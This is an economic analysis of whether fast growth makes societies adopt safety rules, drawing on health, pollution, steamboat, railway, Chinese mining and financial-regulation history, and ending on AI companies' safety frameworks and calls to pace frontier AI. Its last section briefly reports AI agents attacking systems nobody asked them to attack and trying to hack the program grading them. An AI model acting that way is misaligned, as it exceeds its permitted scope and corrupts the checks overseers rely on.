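Comparing rich and poor areas may miss part of the effect of income. When a whole country gets richer, companies have more reason to invent treatments and governments can afford more generous insurance, and both reach rich and poor areas alike. Sheila Smith, Joseph Newhouse and Mark Freeland estimated in 2009 that new medical technology explained 27% to 48% of the growth in American health spending since 1960, and that rising income explained a similar share. Some of that technology exists because rich customers wanted it, so the effects of technology and income can't be cleanly separated.

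Prices explain part of the increase in health spending too. Nursing and surgery are hard to speed up, so their prices rise as wages rise elsewhere in the economy (Baumol's cost disease), and the United States pays more than other rich countries for the same drugs and procedures. But Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites evidence from Jones that the real quantity of health services has also risen a good deal, as has health's share of research spending. Clancy calls this a "pivot to safety", and also cites a sharp rise since 1970 in what American companies spend to comply with health, safety and environmental rules.

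More recent figures fit the theory less well. Health spending was a little over 17% of American GDP in 2010 and 17.6% in 2023, though income per head grew by about a fifth over that period. To reach the 33% that Hall and Jones projected for the middle of the century, the share would have to rise by more than half a percentage point a year after 2023. Much of this spending also goes on comfort, such as new hips and better hospital rooms, and does little to lengthen life.

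### Pollution that rose and then fell

The best-known case that economic growth eventually reduces pollution is *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), by the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger. It compared incomes with readings from a United Nations network that monitored city air and rivers around the world. Sulphur dioxide, which comes mostly from burning coal, rose with income until a country reached about $4,000 per head in 1985 dollars (about $12,000 today) and then fell. Smoke peaked at about $6,000, and most other pollutants before $8,000. This rise and fall became known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Grossman and Krueger believed that pollution fell because richer citizens demanded stricter rules, not as an automatic result of growth.

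Nancy Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998) explains the shape using a model much like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, but with pollution in place of the hazard rate. Past a certain income, society starts to give up some output for cleaner methods. If damage is proportional to pollution, pollution from then on is proportional to c^(1−γ). Each doubling of consumption halves pollution if γ is 2, leaves it unchanged if γ is 1 and raises it by 41% if γ is 0.5.

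Pollution can fall without anyone caring more about clean air, because cleaner technology gets cheaper or dirty industries move abroad. So the falling side of the curve doesn't necessarily mean that γ is above 1, which most of the wage studies contradict.

Later statisticians doubted the curve. In 2001, David Stern and Michael Common found that sulphur emissions began to fall at an income of about $9,000 per head if they used only rich countries, but at more than $100,000 if they used the whole world. In 2002, William Harbaugh, Arik Levinson and David Wilson repeated the original analysis with corrected readings, more cities and ten more years of data, and found little support for an inverted U in sulphur dioxide, smoke or dust. Income and pollution also both drift over time, so they can appear related when they aren't. Sulphur emissions fell in many countries in the same years, whatever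 their incomes, which looks more like the spread of new technology and rules than like each country passing an income threshold.

The idea that richer societies pay more for safety has held up best for harms that people can see or smell and that their own government can stop, such as smoke, sewage in rivers and sulphur dioxide in cities. Even for these, higher income seems to help but doesn't determine when pollution falls. The idea has held up much less well for carbon dioxide, whose damage arrives decades later and falls mostly on other countries. Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Thomas Selden estimated in 1995 that carbon dioxide emissions per head would peak at an income of about $35,000 per head, but a different and equally reasonable formula put the peak at more than $8 million. Some rich countries have since passed a peak, and British emissions per head are less than half what they were in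 the early 1970s. But world emissions reached a record in 2024.

This is the free-riding that delays a single country in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. A city that cleans its air gets nearly all the benefit, while a country that cuts carbon dioxide gets only a small part of it. Preventing an AI catastrophe would be like cutting carbon dioxide, because one country's caution would protect everyone. The AI problem could be worse, since the climate warms measurably before the worst damage and an AI catastrophe might come without such warning. AI harms such as fraud and faked videos are more like local air pollution, so richer societies may deal with those first and leave the shared danger until later.

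Countries have occasionally acted in time to deal with a shared and delayed harm. In 1987 they agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the planet from ultraviolet light. Substitutes turned out to be cheap, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Poorer countries also joined, with extra time and financial help, so countries did not need high incomes to accept a common rule.

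### America's decade of safety laws

The United States is the clearest example of a burst of safety regulation after a long period of growth. Income per head rose by more than half between 1947 and 1966. Congress then passed a national car safety law in 1966, a coal mine safety law in 1969, and a workplace safety law and a Clean Air Act in 1970. The Clean Air Act, which the Senate passed by 73 votes to none, ordered car makers to cut exhaust emissions by about 90% within roughly five years. By the end of 1974, Congress had also passed laws on clean water, consumer products and drinking water.

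Rising incomes probably contributed. At an income elasticity of 1.5, the rise in income since 1947 would have roughly doubled what Americans would pay for the same reduction in risk. At 0.5, it would have added a quarter. Safety was also improving before the main laws passed. Deaths at work fell from about 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 18 in 1970, partly because people left mines and farms for safer jobs, and no doubt partly because better-paid workers were harder to recruit for dangerous jobs.

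But a slow rise in income can't explain why so many laws came at once. Growth had made some dangers worse. Americans drove more, and road deaths rose 40% between 1961 and 1966. Injury rates in manufacturing rose by more than a quarter during the 1960s. Even if their willingness to pay for safety hadn't changed, Americans would have wanted more protection against those dangers.

Much of the timing of these laws depended on scandals, disasters and protests. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, accused car makers of neglecting safety, and General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him. The company's president had to apologise before a Senate committee in March 1966, and President Johnson signed the car safety law that September. The mine law followed a 1968 explosion that killed 78 men at Farmington, West Virginia, and a strike by tens of thousands of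 miners over black lung disease. Around 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, eight months before the Clean Air Act became law.

An earlier disaster had led to a much weaker response. In 1948 industrial smog killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, and Congress responded seven years later with money for research. That fits the idea that the country was not yet rich enough to act, but scientists also knew less about air pollution then, and there was no large environmental movement to use what they knew.

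Other cases are evidence against an income threshold. In 1938, during the Depression, Congress required drug companies to show that new drugs were safe, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people. Britain passed its own Clean Air Act in 1956, four years after a deadly London smog, when its income per head was about half of America's in 1970.

The benefits of the Clean Air Act also exceeded its costs by so much that even a much poorer country should have wanted it. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1997 that clean air rules cost about $0.5 trillion between 1970 and 1990 and brought about $22 trillion in benefits, nearly all from avoided deaths. Even if Americans had valued their lives half as much, the benefits would have been about twenty times the cost. The change by 1970 was mainly that people knew about the harm and had organised to stop it. Growth may have helped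 indirectly, since it provided the universities, televisions and spare time that the campaigns relied on.

Support for some of the rules weakened when growth stopped. After the 1973 oil shock, Congress postponed the exhaust limits, and in 1974 it cancelled a requirement that cars refuse to start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Americans were still richer than when Congress passed the car safety law, so the level of income was not the only thing that mattered. Drivers hated the seat belt device whatever their income, but the delay to the exhaust limits suggests that people accept the cost of safety more readily when they feel their incomes are rising. A boom might therefore increase support for safety even before it made people much richer.

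### Decades of growth in a few months

All of this evidence comes from growth far slower than a doubling of output every year. At that rate, the United States would repeat its growth from 1947 to 1966 in about eight months, and Taiwan would repeat its 15 years of growth in about 16 months.

In all the long-run data, income rises over time, while scientists measure harms, campaigners organise and officials learn to write rules. Comparisons between people at the same moment mostly give income elasticities of 1 or less, while the figures of 1.5 and above come mainly from societies that had decades to change. If the passage of time explains the difference, a sudden boom would produce only the lower elasticities, and people would offer the same share of their income for safety as before, or a smaller one.

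Households would also have to receive the income, and in Taiwan their earnings grew much more slowly than output. In an AI boom the gap could be wider if most of the early gains went to the owners of chips and data centres, or were reinvested in building more of them.

Even if the prospect of wealth immediately made people willing to pay more for safety, they would still need effective safety measures to buy. The president signed the car safety law only ten months after Nader's book came out. This was possible because crash researchers had already spent more than ten years finding out what kills people in collisions. In an economy that doubled every year, output would have grown a thousandfold during that research.

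## What happened to safety rules during past booms

If fast growth makes caution more expensive, we would expect industries to fight safety rules hardest during booms, and governments to be most willing to give in then. But if people accept costs more readily while their incomes are rising, we would expect governments to pass rules in good times and relax them in bad ones. The history of rules for steamboats, railways, coal mines, city air and banks includes examples of both patterns.

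### Steamboats

Steamboat travel on the Mississippi and its tributaries grew by about 21% a year between 1825 and 1838, faster than any large economy has grown for long. The boats' boilers often exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) lists how far passengers and crews travelled each year and how many died in explosions. The table averages those figures over several periods.

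| | Miles travelled a year, all people (millions) | Deaths a year | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 90 | 18 | 20 |
| 1833–37 | 397 | 87 | 22 |
| 1839–43 | 776 | 63 | 8 |
| 1848–52 | 1,699 | 180 | 11 |
| 1853–60 | 2,594 | 72 | 3 |

Much of the danger on steamboats came from saving time. A boat that let its steam pressure drop at a landing had to rebuild it before leaving, so crews kept the fires burning while passengers got on and off. But the main engine drove the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so they stopped when the boat did. The water ran low, the exposed metal weakened, and most explosions happened at or near docks. Avoiding this danger meant a delay at every stop. Shortly before 1852, many boats installed a separate pump that kept working while the boat stood still, so owners could improve safety by buying a pump instead of accepting delays.

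In 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people, Congress considered restricting high-pressure boilers. In 1832, after another near Memphis killed about 60, it considered federal inspections. Neither bill passed. Opponents, mostly Democrats, argued that the Constitution protected owners' property from such interference. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, each state's law covered only travel within its borders, so it was almost useless on a river that crossed several states.

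Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in July 1838, three months after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The boom had already ended, and Sutch's *Business cycle turning dates and duration-annual* lists 1838 as a low point for the economy. The law was weak and cost owners little. They paid $5 for each of two inspections a year, the inspector's only income from the job, and the law didn't say what inspectors should look for.

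Deaths per mile fell by almost two thirds after 1838, but Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect, because explosions per mile had been falling since the 1820s. The slump may also have reduced deaths. Traffic grew by less than 5% a year from 1839 to 1843, so owners would have had less need to hire inexperienced engineers, some of whom had trained for only three months.

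Congress passed the second, much stricter law in 1852, in the middle of a boom. Traffic grew by almost 14% that year. The law limited boilers' working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test every boiler once a year at one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors could also order repairs and license engineers and pilots. Owners on the east coast mostly opposed the law, but owners on the western rivers wanted a new inspection system, partly because the government would pay for it.

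Western owners also pressed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the owners may have wanted the government to pay for training and selection, or that licensing solved a prisoners' dilemma. Each owner could save money by hiring an unqualified engineer, and licensing stopped all of them from doing so. In the second case, the owners were like Frank and Sunstein's two workers, who would both be better off if neither could take the dangerous job.

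The 1852 law seems to have worked. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* reported that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system in the law's first seven months, against more than 500 in the same months of 1852. The writer had helped to get the law passed, and the comparison seems to include deaths from causes other than boiler explosions. Langlois and colleagues put deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers at about 240 in all of 1852 and about 10 in 1853.

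Projecting the earlier trend forward, they estimate that the law cut explosions per mile by 77% in 1853 but by only 42% in 1860, when boats would have been safer even without it. These estimates may understate the law's effect on deaths, because the table shows that deaths per mile had not fallen during the 1840s.

The law also depended on research that was slow to reach the people who needed it. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories about why boilers burst. It printed only 500 separate copies of its report. In 1849 the government circulated long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

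It took 28 years to get from the first bill to a law that worked, and traffic grew about 40-fold in that time. An industry that doubled every year would grow that much in a little over five years.

### Couplers and brakes

American railways grew more slowly than steamboat traffic had. Track length rose from about 31,000 miles in 1860 to 168,000 in 1890, almost 6% a year. To join two freight cars, a worker stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. To slow the train, brakemen climbed along the roofs of the moving cars and turned a brake wheel on each.

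In his *Fourth Annual Message* of December 1892, Benjamin Harrison told Congress that Americans had never been so prosperous, and asked it for the fourth year running to protect railway workers. In the year to June 1891, 2,660 of them had died at work and 26,140 had been injured. Coupling cars caused nearly 16% of the deaths and over 36% of the injuries.

An automatic coupler closed when two cars met, and a worker could release it with a rod from the side of the train. In an April 1892 address printed in *American Railway Management*, a speaker at the American Railway Association estimated that changing the couplers on more than a million cars would cost over $25 million. That was roughly $25 for a car worth about $500.

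The railways had little financial reason to buy the couplers for safety alone. A worker's death cost them perhaps $200 at the time, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. At that rate, a year's coupling deaths cost the whole industry about $85,000, or a third of one per cent of the price of the couplers. Injuries would have added to this, and the new equipment also made railways more productive, but workers still bore most of the cost of accidents.

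A railway also gained little by acting alone, because freight cars travelled over many companies' lines. If a fifth of all cars had the new coupler and trains mixed them at random, only one in 25 pairs of neighbouring cars would have it on both cars. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, gives the same explanation for the slow spread of air brakes, which let the driver stop the whole train from the engine. By 1889, 92% of passenger cars had them, but less than 8% of freight cars did. The same companies owned both kinds of car, so a difference in wealth doesn't explain the gap. Passengers' safety attracted more public attention than brakemen's, but passenger cars were also much less likely to end up in another company's train.

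The railways understood this problem. In April 1891 the speaker in another address in *American Railway Management* said that their association could help most by arranging the "simultaneous adoption" of safety devices. The railways had agreed on a standard coupler the previous October, so the speaker argued that compulsion was unnecessary and might even do harm. In 1884 Massachusetts had ordered railways to use couplers chosen by its railroad commissioners, who approved several designs that did not couple with one another. By April 1892 the railways had fitted their standard coupler to about 200,000 cars.

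This was a reasonable objection to a hasty rule, but it did not show that the railways would finish converting their cars voluntarily. The remaining cars were presumably harder to convert than new ones, and a railway could save money by delaying while its neighbours paid.

Some railways came to support a federal rule because state laws conflicted, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993). The House approved the final bill, now known as the Safety Appliance Act, by 181 votes to 85, and it became law in March 1893. From 1898, it required automatic couplers and enough power brakes to control each train. It also allowed railways that complied to refuse badly equipped cars from other lines.

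Congress passed the law at the end of a boom, two months after the economy had peaked, according to HET Website's *The US Business Cycle*. Many railways then asked for more time because the depression that followed had left them unable to buy the equipment, and the regulator extended the deadline to August 1900.

| | Trainmen employed | Coupling deaths per 1,000 | Coupling injuries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
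| 1893 | 180,000 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,000 | 1.1 | 35 |
| 1897 | 161,000 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 1902 | 225,000 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1907 | 318,000 | 0.9 | 13 |

The injury rates, calculated from McDonald's figures, had fallen a long way before the law took effect. Part of the drop in 1894 probably came from the depression, when fewer and more experienced men handled less traffic. But the rate fell again, by more than half, between 1897 and 1902, while business was recovering and the railways were hiring, which is hard to explain without the new couplers. The later rise may reflect busier railways and better reporting of accidents.

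The common standard dealt with the objection that a railway could not usefully act alone, and the law added a deadline for everyone to comply. Railways still objected to the price, as the requests for delay show. By 1910, over 99% of equipment had automatic couplers, according to Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*.

### China's coal mines

China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year from 1978 to 2010. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose their jobs, if their provinces grew quickly. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in 2012, finding that promotion depended on connections to senior leaders, not on growth. Lower-ranking officials had other reasons to favour growth, including tax revenue and, in coal districts, their own shares in the mines.

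About 7,000 Chinese coal miners died at work in 2002, according to the official count. That was about 4.9 deaths for every million tonnes of coal, well over a hundred times the American rate. Small local mines produced about a third of the coal but had roughly two thirds of the deaths.

Political ties seem to have made workplaces more dangerous. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared listed companies in hazardous industries. Workers at companies whose executives had held senior government posts died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. In years without deaths, inspectors reported fewer serious violations at the connected companies, but this difference disappeared after a fatal accident. This suggests that connections helped companies avoid paying for precautions. The gap in death rates was smaller in provinces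 where local officials had to meet safety targets to win promotion.

Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie reached a similar conclusion about coal in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017). Death rates rose when the central government handed control of mine safety to the provinces. They rose more where the official in charge was a native of the province, who could more easily collude with mine owners.

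The government had already begun trying to close small mines in 1998, when growth had slowed and there was too much coal. The closures also protected large state mines from falling prices. Many small mines reopened once demand took off after 2001. In this case a boom did undo a safety measure, because keeping a mine shut now meant giving up a large profit.

The next attempt succeeded during an even faster boom. In 2004 the central government set each province a limit on accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded it hurt their chances of promotion. Three explosions then killed more than 500 miners in under four months. In 2005 the government raised the rank of its safety agency, ordered officials to give up their shares in mines and began closing small mines by the thousand. Local officials and owners resisted because the mines provided jobs, taxes and private income. Inspectors estimated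 that large state mines needed about 69 billion yuan of overdue safety investment, or 0.4% of that year's GDP.

Deaths fell from 4.9 per million tonnes in 2002 to 2.8 in 2005 and 1.5 in 2007, when the economy grew by 14%. By 2012 the rate was below 0.4. Some of the reported improvement is false. In another study, Fisman and Wang found that provinces reported suspiciously many totals just below their ceilings and few just above. But provinces that passed the safety targets on to city officials reported larger falls, and hiding deaths is unlikely to account for a drop of more than 90%.

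Higher incomes cannot explain when coal mining deaths fell in China. Income per head rose about 2.4-fold between 1990 and 2000, while the official death rate stayed at roughly 6 per million tonnes. Over the ten years from 2002, income rose about 2.6-fold and the death rate fell by 92%. Growth did make safety easier to pay for, since high coal prices helped large mines buy machinery, and miners could find other work. But the large fall came after orders from the central government changed what officials stood to lose. Public anger over the explosions probably helped produce those orders, though nobody can measure how much, because China's leaders do not publish their reasons or face elections.

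### China's air

Chinese cities had dirty air throughout the boom, but the government began its most serious campaign against it after growth had slowed. In January 2013 the American embassy in Beijing recorded hourly fine-particle levels more than thirty times the daily limit that the World Health Organization then recommended. The embassy published its readings, so residents could compare them with the official ones, and the smog became a national scandal.

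In September 2013, China's government ordered Beijing and the surrounding region to cut fine-particle pollution by a quarter by 2017. Government researchers expected the national plan to need about 1.7 trillion yuan of investment over five years, or roughly 0.5% of GDP. Much of the burden fell on Hebei, the province around Beijing. Hebei made about a quarter of the country's steel, and it had to close mills that its local governments depended on for taxes and jobs.

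Beijing's average level of fine particles fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017. Official pollution figures also became more reliable. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu found that reported levels of larger particles jumped by 35% when cities switched to automatic monitors that local officials couldn't easily tamper with. But in the winter of 2017 the anti-pollution campaign left some households without heating after banning their coal stoves, and the government had to let them burn coal again.

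Income mattered more here than in the mines, because a richer and better educated urban public cared about its children's lungs and could afford gas heating. But incomes had been rising for decades while the air stayed dirty. The smog turned a familiar harm into a political problem, and orders from the central government then gave officials a reason to act.

The slowdown also made the orders easier to obey. China's growth had fallen from over 10% in 2010 to under 8% in 2013, and the country had far more steel capacity than it could use, so closing a mill often sacrificed little. This and the mine closures of 1998 fit the view that caution requires less sacrifice when growth is slow. The closures of 2005 show that a government can still force closures when growth is fast, if it makes officials' careers depend on carrying them out.

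### Financial rules

Risky loans look safe during a boom, unlike dangerous mines, which kill more people when they are busy. While house prices rise, a borrower who can't keep up the payments can sell the house or borrow more against it, so the lender records few losses. Rising prices also increase the losses that will follow if prices fall. By the time the danger is greatest, lenders, voters and regulators have seen years of good results.

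Jihad Dagher's *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, examines ten famous financial booms and busts since the eighteenth century. Governments often loosened rules, subsidised credit or supervised lenders more lightly during the boom, then tightened the rules after the crash. Some of the new rules did not last through the next boom.

The United States tightened its financial rules after a crash and loosened them around the time of a later boom. In 1933, after the 1929 stock market crash and thousands of bank failures, Congress separated ordinary banking from most securities dealing. It removed much of that separation in 1999, near the peak of the dot-com boom, and a year later exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation. Banks had argued that the old rules were outdated and helped foreign competitors.

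In 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and a series of accounting scandals, the Senate voted 99 to 0 for stricter rules on company accounts. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The Basel rules, which require banks to hold capital against losses, were also introduced after a debt crisis and tightened after a later one. In 2018, after almost nine years of economic expansion, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also lighter rules and hesitant supervision.

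There is evidence for both parts of the mechanism Dagher describes, in which success lowers perceived risk and profits pay for lobbying. Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong studied bank shares in 20 developed countries from 1920 to 2012. After unusually fast growth in lending, bank shares became more likely to crash, yet investors had not demanded a higher return for holding them. The investors seem to have overlooked the risk, even though their own money was at stake.

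*A Fistful of Dollars* (Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel, 2011) found that American mortgage lenders that lobbied on lending rules made riskier loans before 2008, and that their shares did worse during the crisis. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the risky loans, because lenders that planned to take risks had more reason to lobby.

Governments do not always loosen rules in booms and tighten them in slumps. In 1720 the British Parliament restricted new joint-stock companies while share prices were soaring, but the South Sea Company, whose own shares were at the centre of the bubble, supported the law because it hurt rivals for investors' money. In October 1982, during a severe recession, Congress gave struggling savings banks more freedom to make risky loans, hoping that higher earnings would rescue them. Many failed by the end of the decade, costing taxpayers well over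 $100 billion. Governments sometimes loosen rules in a slump because a struggling industry can argue that it can't afford them.

Abdul Abiad and Ashoka Mody found a similar pattern in a broader study of 35 countries between 1973 and 1996, which included countries and years without a famous crash. Banking crises tended to set back the loosening of financial rules, while crises in a country's foreign payments tended to speed it up. A crisis therefore makes change more likely, but whether the change adds or removes rules depends on what people blame for the crisis.

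### Public concern and deaths over the business cycle

Research on climate change suggests that people pay more attention to danger in good times, contrary to Dagher's pattern. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen studied the American recession of 2007–09 in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (2010). When unemployment rose in a state, its residents searched Google less often for "global warming" and more often for "unemployment". In surveys, people in states with higher unemployment were less likely to say that global warming was happening or to support action against it. In Californian counties where unemployment rose, fewer people named the environment as the most important issue for the state.

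Gallup has long asked Americans whether protecting the environment or economic growth should come first if they conflict, and the answers show a similar pattern. The share choosing the environment was 67% in 2000, at the end of a long boom. It was 36% in 2011 and 65% in 2019.

Later studies disagree. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal also blamed the recession for the fall in concern, using data from America and Europe. But Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz followed the same Americans from 2008 to 2011 and found little sign that people lost concern because their own finances or their local economy got worse. They thought a change in what politicians were saying explained the fall better.

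The pandemic was another test, because it combined a deep recession with a frightening new problem. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people in 2019 and June 2020 and found that concern about climate change had held up. Government income support may have softened the recession's effect, and lockdowns kept many people at home, so this was not an ordinary slump. Still, a weak economy doesn't always reduce concern about a distant danger.

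None of these studies measured what people would pay. People may worry less about the climate in a recession because jobs seem more urgent, yet still value a given cut in emissions as much as before. Even when concern was higher, in the boom years before 2008, Congress failed to pass a general limit on carbon emissions.

Booms may make people more willing to pay for safety, but they also bring more danger. In *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000), Christopher Ruhm compared American states from 1972 to 1991 and found that when unemployment rose by one percentage point, total deaths fell by about 0.5% and road deaths by about 3%, although suicides rose. During booms, people drive more, work longer hours and breathe dirtier air. Ruhm reported in 2015 that the link with total deaths had largely disappeared in later data, partly because more people were dying of drug overdoses during downturns.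 But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that the recession of 2007–09 also lowered death rates, partly because the air was cleaner.

Workplaces show the same tendency. Aldrich notes that American injury rates rose when factories, mines and railways ran at full capacity and took on new workers. Manufacturing had 14.9 injuries per million hours worked in 1939 and 18.6 in 1945, at the end of the wartime boom. The rate later fell, then rose again during the 1960s expansion that preceded the federal workplace safety law.

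A boom can therefore lead to a safety law even if people don't value safety more than before. But in finance, the boom hid the danger, and people demanded rules after the crash. So the effect of fast growth on safety rules seems to depend partly on whether growth makes the harm easier or harder to see.

Growth in AI use could strengthen or weaken support for safety rules. Wider use would make frauds and cyberattacks more visible, much as heavier river traffic made steamboat explosions more common. But years of profitable use without a catastrophe could make one seem less likely, as years of rising house prices did with a housing crash.

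### How far the cases can be trusted

Almost every successful rule in these cases followed a visible disaster or a new count of the victims, and relied on an existing remedy. The remedies were also cheap compared with economic growth at the time. New couplers cost about a twentieth of the value of a freight car, and the Chinese programmes cost around half a per cent of a year's output or less. The cases provide little evidence of how a booming society would respond to a safety cost of a tenth of its output, or to a long halt in its fastest-growing industry.

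Safety rules did not consistently tighten in either booms or slumps. Congress passed the weak steamboat law in a slump and the strong one in a boom. The railway law came at the very end of a boom. China closed its mines in a boom and cleaned its air as growth slowed. Financial rules mostly tightened after crashes. With so few cases, even a consistent pattern would be weak evidence. If each of the three American transport laws had been equally likely to pass in a boom or a slump, there would still have been a one-in-four chance of all three passing in the same phase.

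The dates of early booms are also uncertain. Davis (2005), in *An Improved Annual Chronology of U.S. Business Cycles since the 1790's*, points out that the standard chronology puts the United States in recession nearly every other year before the First World War. Earlier researchers had argued that the dates after the Civil War were wrong. A law that seems to have passed during a slump might have passed during a boom under a different chronology.

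Choosing famous cases creates a bigger problem, because a case usually becomes famous through a disaster and the reform that followed. Suppose 100 booming industries neglect some danger, ten suffer a disaster, and eight of those ten then get an effective rule. Someone who studied only the disasters would find that society dealt with the danger 80% of the time, but it did so in only 8% of the industries. Some of the other 90 would have been lucky, and others would have harmed people too slowly for anyone to notice.

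Dagher's sample of ten crises has the opposite bias. He chose booms that ended in a crash, so his sample can't show how often governments loosened financial rules without a crash, or prevented one by keeping the rules strict through a boom. People also write less about crashes that were prevented. Abiad and Mody avoided part of this problem by studying many countries year by year, and Ruhm did so by comparing all the states, but nobody has done the same for safety rules across industries.

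The usual route to reform, in which disasters lead to new rules, also requires society to survive the disasters. Steamboat explosions killed hundreds of people, but the country survived and Congress could rewrite the steamboat law in 1852. These cases are therefore relevant to extinction risk mainly if smaller AI accidents come first and people take them as a warning.

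## What AI companies, governments and the public have accepted since 2025

The leading AI companies have grown much faster than steamboat traffic, railways or Chinese coal mining did, so they should offer the most direct evidence on whether a boom makes people more willing to pay for AI safety. So far, companies and governments have mostly accepted audits, tests and paperwork. They have been slower to accept delays, and the clearest exception came from one company in November 2026.

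### What companies promise if a rival goes faster

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and the safeguards they require before training or releasing a more capable model. Several allow for changes in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that Google may not follow its own protocols unless other developers adopt similar ones.

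Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has become more flexible. The first version, from September 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the promise to stop training whenever the necessary safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic instead promised to delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that commitments by one company made little sense while its competitors raced ahead.

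Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled in the six months around that change, so getting richer did not make it more willing to bind itself. That fits the race models, in which rivals' behaviour matters a lot and the level of profit hardly matters. But this is only one company, and Anthropic also said that the science of testing models was less settled than it had hoped.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Both men wanted a common rule, but neither offered to pause first. Workers in Frank and Sunstein's account of risky jobs would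 give the same answer. The two men's answers are weak evidence, though, because agreeing to a hypothetical pause committed them to nothing.

### From an open letter to an accord

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI (the most capable models). Anthropic's plan would have the government test models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wanted the tests to be mandatory and to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

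On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 people had signed by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signers wanted the means to slow down, such as ways of checking that rivals had slowed too, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A letter of September 4 on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) went further and called on the developers to negotiate a pacing agreement at once, with outsiders checking compliance.

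Amodei published his own call, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), on September 12. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

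Neither reason has much to do with wealth. Amodei had come to believe that the danger was greater and that waiting would achieve more. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom advises moving quickly at first and pausing near the end for the same reason. Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. So he feels the harm of delay that counts most heavily in Jones's and Bostrom's calculations, but he still wants to slow down.

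His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second step needs government help, partly because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down.

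*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the call to slow frontier AI development within hours of its release, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, disagreed. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. The executives' positions follow commercial interest fairly closely, since developers lose little if everyone slows down together, while a chip maker loses sales.

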